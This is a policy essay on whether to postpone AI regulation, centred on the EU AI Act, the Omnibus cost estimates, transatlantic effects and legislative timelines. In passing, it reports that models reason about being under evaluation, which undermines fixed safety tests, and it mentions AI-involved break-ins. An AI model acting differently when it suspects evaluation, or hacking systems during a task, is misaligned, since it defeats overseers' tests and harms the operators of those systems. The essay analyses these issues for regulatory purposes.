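In October, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that AI could stay lightly regulated for now because later rules may become excessive, according to EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026). His view reflects a broader belief that much of the American economy ends up overregulated. He offered no data in the post, but the worry is reasonable. A company that has paid for compliance has less reason to want the rules abolished, since they also burden new competitors, and officials seldom campaign to close their own units.

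Both arguments assume that early rules are hard to change. Khutsishvili proposes making them easier to change, with categories that legislators treat as provisional and monitoring by experts from several disciplines. Khutsishvili's argument therefore supports revisable rules and gives little support to waiting. The OECD calls a similar approach anticipatory innovation governance, and Finland has tried building it into its budgeting and the design of regulations.

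The Act already contains some of this flexibility. The Commission can amend the compute threshold without a new law, and this power lasts five years at a time, renewing automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The AI Omnibus also showed that legislators can loosen the Act within months, which counts against Cowen's fear that rules only grow. But the Commission has left the threshold at 10^25 FLOP despite years of complaints, so its power to change it has been of little use so far.

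Under a sunset clause, a rule expires unless legislators renew it, which would force them to decide whether to keep it. Suppose the EU required a particular test for hacking ability until the end of 2028. If the test had become useless by then, the requirement would end without a campaign to repeal it. But a useful rule could also expire if a few governments blocked its renewal or Parliament ran out of time. Expiry dates therefore suit specific tests and thresholds better than the duty to assess systemic risk, which should continue whichever tests are in use.

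The events of 2026 strengthened this objection as it applies to tests. Models' reasoning now often includes the possibility that they may be under evaluation, so a rule that relied on one fixed test would be unwise. The case against having duties is no stronger, because the break-ins were real and people could recognise them without a settled definition of general-purpose AI.

### What the rules cost

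The cost objection gained political weight in 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that heavy administrative burdens can put EU companies at a disadvantage. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, summarises the argument that accumulating rules raise compliance costs and make it harder to enter a market. In July 2025, more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published a letter asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The industry group EAIF (2025) called the timetable "quite ambitious" and thought the standards for high-risk systems were unlikely to be ready on time.

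The Commission largely accepted the argument about timing when it proposed the AI Omnibus. Standards and guidance were late, and many member states had not yet appointed authorities to apply the rules. A company would have had to guess how much logging or human oversight was enough, and perhaps redo the work once the standards appeared. Niestadt gives the Commission's estimates of how much its proposal would save businesses in administrative costs.

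| Proposed change | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI | €222.75 million |
| High-risk rules start later | €68 million to €204 million |
| Companies slightly too large to count as small get lighter treatment | €2.5 million |
| All changes to the Act | Up to €429.5 million a year |

The Commission's own memorandum, included in Riigikantselei's *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025), a file from Estonia's Government Office, estimates savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million. Apart from consultations, the Commission relied mainly on internal analysis. It did no separate impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no real alternatives to compare. Niestadt notes that EU institutions have agreed such proposals should generally have one, and the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank,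 also questions whether the package is only technical. The European Commission (2025) has also advertised savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers a whole package of digital laws, including data and cybersecurity laws.

These estimates are weak evidence against rules for frontier models. More than half of the maximum saving comes from dropping a duty to train staff, and none of the listed savings comes from the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission also counted what companies would save by complying later, but not the harm that faulty systems might do to people in the meantime. However, the Commission originally put the maximum cost for a company at €10,000 and now concedes that several of its early estimates may have been too low.

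Nobody has measured how much the Act slows the adoption of AI. Niestadt cites researchers who fear that it will hinder deployment and others who think clear rules will encourage it by building trust. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, also made the trust argument in autumn 2026. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so they cannot have imposed their full burden. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* predicts that it will be years before anyone can assess the law's full impact.

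The cost objection is still persuasive for small European companies that make or use high-risk systems. A compliance bill of €10,000 is 1% of turnover for a firm that takes in €1 million a year, but a negligible share for a bank. However, the small and medium-sized companies the Commission consulted asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. The Omnibus gave businesses more time anyway. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), members approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

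For frontier models, most of the cost falls on American companies. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) of ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, objects to this, arguing that compliance costs and fines could weaken American companies against Chinese rivals that sell little in Europe. The fines depend on a company's total turnover. Nagrath cites the Act's highest maximum fine, 7%, which is for banned practices, but the maximum for model providers is 3%. For Microsoft, which took in $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, 3% is about $8.5 billion. Its AI business was earning at an annual rate of about $13 billion, so the fine would take nearly two thirds of a year's AI revenue.

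That could be a real burden, but it is a maximum, and the Commission must set each fine in proportion to the infringement. A fine based only on AI revenue could be too small to deter a company with large profits elsewhere. Nagrath doesn't estimate the cost of the safety duties themselves. The break-ins don't reduce that cost, but they make the benefit of the duties easier to see.

### Rules for an industry based elsewhere

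The Next Web wrote in July that Europe is "refereeing a contest it is not competing in". The Stanford AI Index that Nagrath cites recorded 40 American foundation models and three European ones, and American chatbots receive more than 95% of chatbot traffic in Europe. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who monitors the Act, said Europe lacked "the capital to finance our own alternatives". An EU envoy warned that Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the US and China (Euronews, 2026). With so little time, critics would rather put political effort into computing centres and investment than into rules.

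Some critics say the rules will bind hardly anyone, while others see a different danger, that the rules will drive models out of Europe. The EU has long regulated products it mostly imports, such as toys, most of which come from China and still have to meet European safety rules. The same approach works for any AI developer that wants European customers, and it gives Europeans some say over technology they depend on but don't own.

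So far the Act has changed what companies do without driving them away. According to Axios, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the Act, and OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data. But transparency duties are a small burden. A company that accepts a watermark might still leave Europe, or release its models there later, if it had to open its research to inspectors or slow that research down.

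Losing access to American models would hurt European companies, since Nagrath reports that more than 76% of the German companies that use AI rely on them. But Europeans could also lose access for reasons other than EU rules. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and that the company disabled the models for every customer within hours. Looser EU rules would not have protected European customers from that order.

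The gap between Europe and the United States on safety may also narrow. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of the US Congress, one from each party, introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to throttle or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that Europe had already written into law much of what Amodei was asking for. If American law required similar safeguards, companies would gain little by avoiding Europe.

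The events of 2026 did not weaken one part of this objection, which is that the EU has little power over a developer that trains and uses its models abroad and sells nothing in Europe. Such a company could cause an accident that reached European networks, and no European rule adopted now or later would do much to prevent it.

### Resilience and institutions first

Some people would put stronger institutions and better defences ahead of rules for systems that don't exist yet. They often cite Kapoor and two colleagues, whose position is more demanding and who don't say that rules for developers should wait. The three researchers call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. In November they announced a non-profit to study how society can adapt to advanced AI.

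Kapoor and colleagues see aligning models as only one of many defences, and resilience as the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a safeguard at one company cannot protect a hospital from an attacker who uses another company's model. The hospital also needs patched software, tested backups and staff who can work without the network. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who rely mainly on slowing AI down, and also those who want to shield existing organisations from it. They say institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. In medicine, for example, they would ask how to make drug trials faster instead of simply noting that trials will delay AI's benefits.

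This is the best of the five arguments, and the break-ins made it stronger, because the victims had to rely on their own defences. It is also a practical concern for the AI Office, which has few experts. The time they spend on a company's account of an unlikely catastrophe leaves them less time to help a power grid prepare for more likely attacks.

Resilience is a poor reason to postpone rules for developers, though. A hospital can't prepare for an attack it doesn't know is possible, and the developer is usually the first to know what a new model can do. Reports and outside tests give defenders that information. Resilience also takes years to build, and it helps least against an event too large to recover from.

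The sceptics accept several such rules themselves. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) sets out where they agree with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Both sides support transparency from developers, independent audits and better tracking of AI by governments, and both agree that nobody should allow AI to improve itself recursively without monitoring. People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can therefore still agree on a good part of what to require now.

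### Five years from proposal to enforcement

All five arguments depend on governments being able to keep waiting, but a government that decides to act still has to pass a law. The AI Act's dates show how long that can take.

| Stage | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 21 April 2021 | 9 December 2023 | 31.5 |
| Final text and formal adoption | 9 December 2023 | 1 August 2024 | 8 |
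| Wait until duties on model providers applied | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 12 |
| Wait until the Commission could enforce them | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 12 |
| Total | | | 63.5 |

The total is just over five years and three months. The Commission made its proposal 19 months before ChatGPT was released. Judging the legislators by that total is somewhat unfair, because the proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. The process took a little over three years from June 2023, when Parliament adopted the first version that took full account of them. Legislators also set aside the last 24 months for companies and officials to prepare, and could choose a shorter period next time.

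EU lawmakers can move faster, as they did with the AI Omnibus, but new duties would probably take longer to agree on than a postponement.

Delays in regulation matter more when models improve faster. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before. If all models did the same, they would change as much in the five years it took to make a law as they would have in ten years at the old pace. That is a large assumption, since the estimate covers one company and the acceleration may not last.

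In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma governments face. While a technology is new, they can still change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it has become expensive. Rules for frontier models written in 2021 would have lacked evidence about agents, because agents of this kind barely existed. If governments wait until 2032, they might have excellent evidence but be unwilling to disrupt the companies they need to regulate.

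The usual response to the dilemma is to start with transparency, because reports provide evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* explains why this may be too slow. Amodei had recommended starting with transparency to avoid rules that amounted to "safety theater", while predicting that powerful AI was one or two years away. A government that collected reports for a year and then spent three years on a law would finish well after the predicted date. Amodei has since called for binding rules.

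### When waiting is the better choice

Legislators can safely wait no longer than the time until the danger arrives minus the time they need to make the rules. The table applies this to three possible dates for the danger and three rulemaking times, which are eight months (as for the Omnibus), three years (a slow amendment) and 63.5 months (as for the original Act).

| Danger arrives in | Law takes 8 months | Law takes 3 years | Law takes 63.5 months |
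|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Can wait 16 months | 1 year late | More than 3 years late |
| 5 years | Can wait over 4 years | Can wait 2 years | A few months late |
| 10 years | Can wait over 9 years | Can wait 7 years | Can wait nearly 5 years |

The top row corresponds to the slower end of Amodei's forecast. Kapoor et al. suggest slower progress, with AI systems still failing at routine tasks and unsuitable for work that demands high reliability through at least 2029. Their forecast dates from November 2025, before METR measured the acceleration. Unreliable systems can also be dangerous, because an agent that fails at bookkeeping can still break into a server.

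Cost matters as well as timing, since companies must pay to comply with a rule even if the danger it addresses never arises. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule costs companies €100 million a year and reduces by a tenth the chance of an accident that would do €50 billion of damage. If that chance is 4% a year without the rule, the rule prevents expected damage of €200 million a year, twice its cost. At 2% it breaks even, and below that it costs companies more than the public gains.

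Waiting could also produce a better rule. Suppose three years of research would raise the rule's net benefit from €100 million a year to €150 million. Waiting would forgo €300 million, which the extra €50 million a year would take six years to make up. Even then, waiting is the better choice only if passing the early rule would have prevented legislators from adopting the better one. Otherwise, they could pass the early rule, improve it after three years, and get both benefits.

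Waiting is sensible when the danger is distant or unlikely, when a law could follow quickly once the danger became clear, when early rules would be hard to undo, and when any damage in the meantime could be repaired. Several of these conditions hold for hiring software. Standards were being developed, people can appeal against some wrong decisions, and the GDPR already gives applicants some protection, so a 16-month postponement was defensible even though it will harm some applicants.

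The conditions are much harder to meet for frontier models. Forecasts differ by years, and legislators can't know in advance which is right. If they require reports and containment now and the danger turns out to be distant, companies will have spent money on paperwork and sealed test environments, and legislators can relax the rules. If they wait and the danger is close, no later law can undo the damage. That asymmetry supports cheap, revisable duties today more strongly than it supports a licensing system or a limit on the pace of research, which could cost far more and would be harder to dismantle. Waiting another year or two for evidence before adopting those stronger measures could be worthwhile, provided officials use the time to collect it and have a draft ready.
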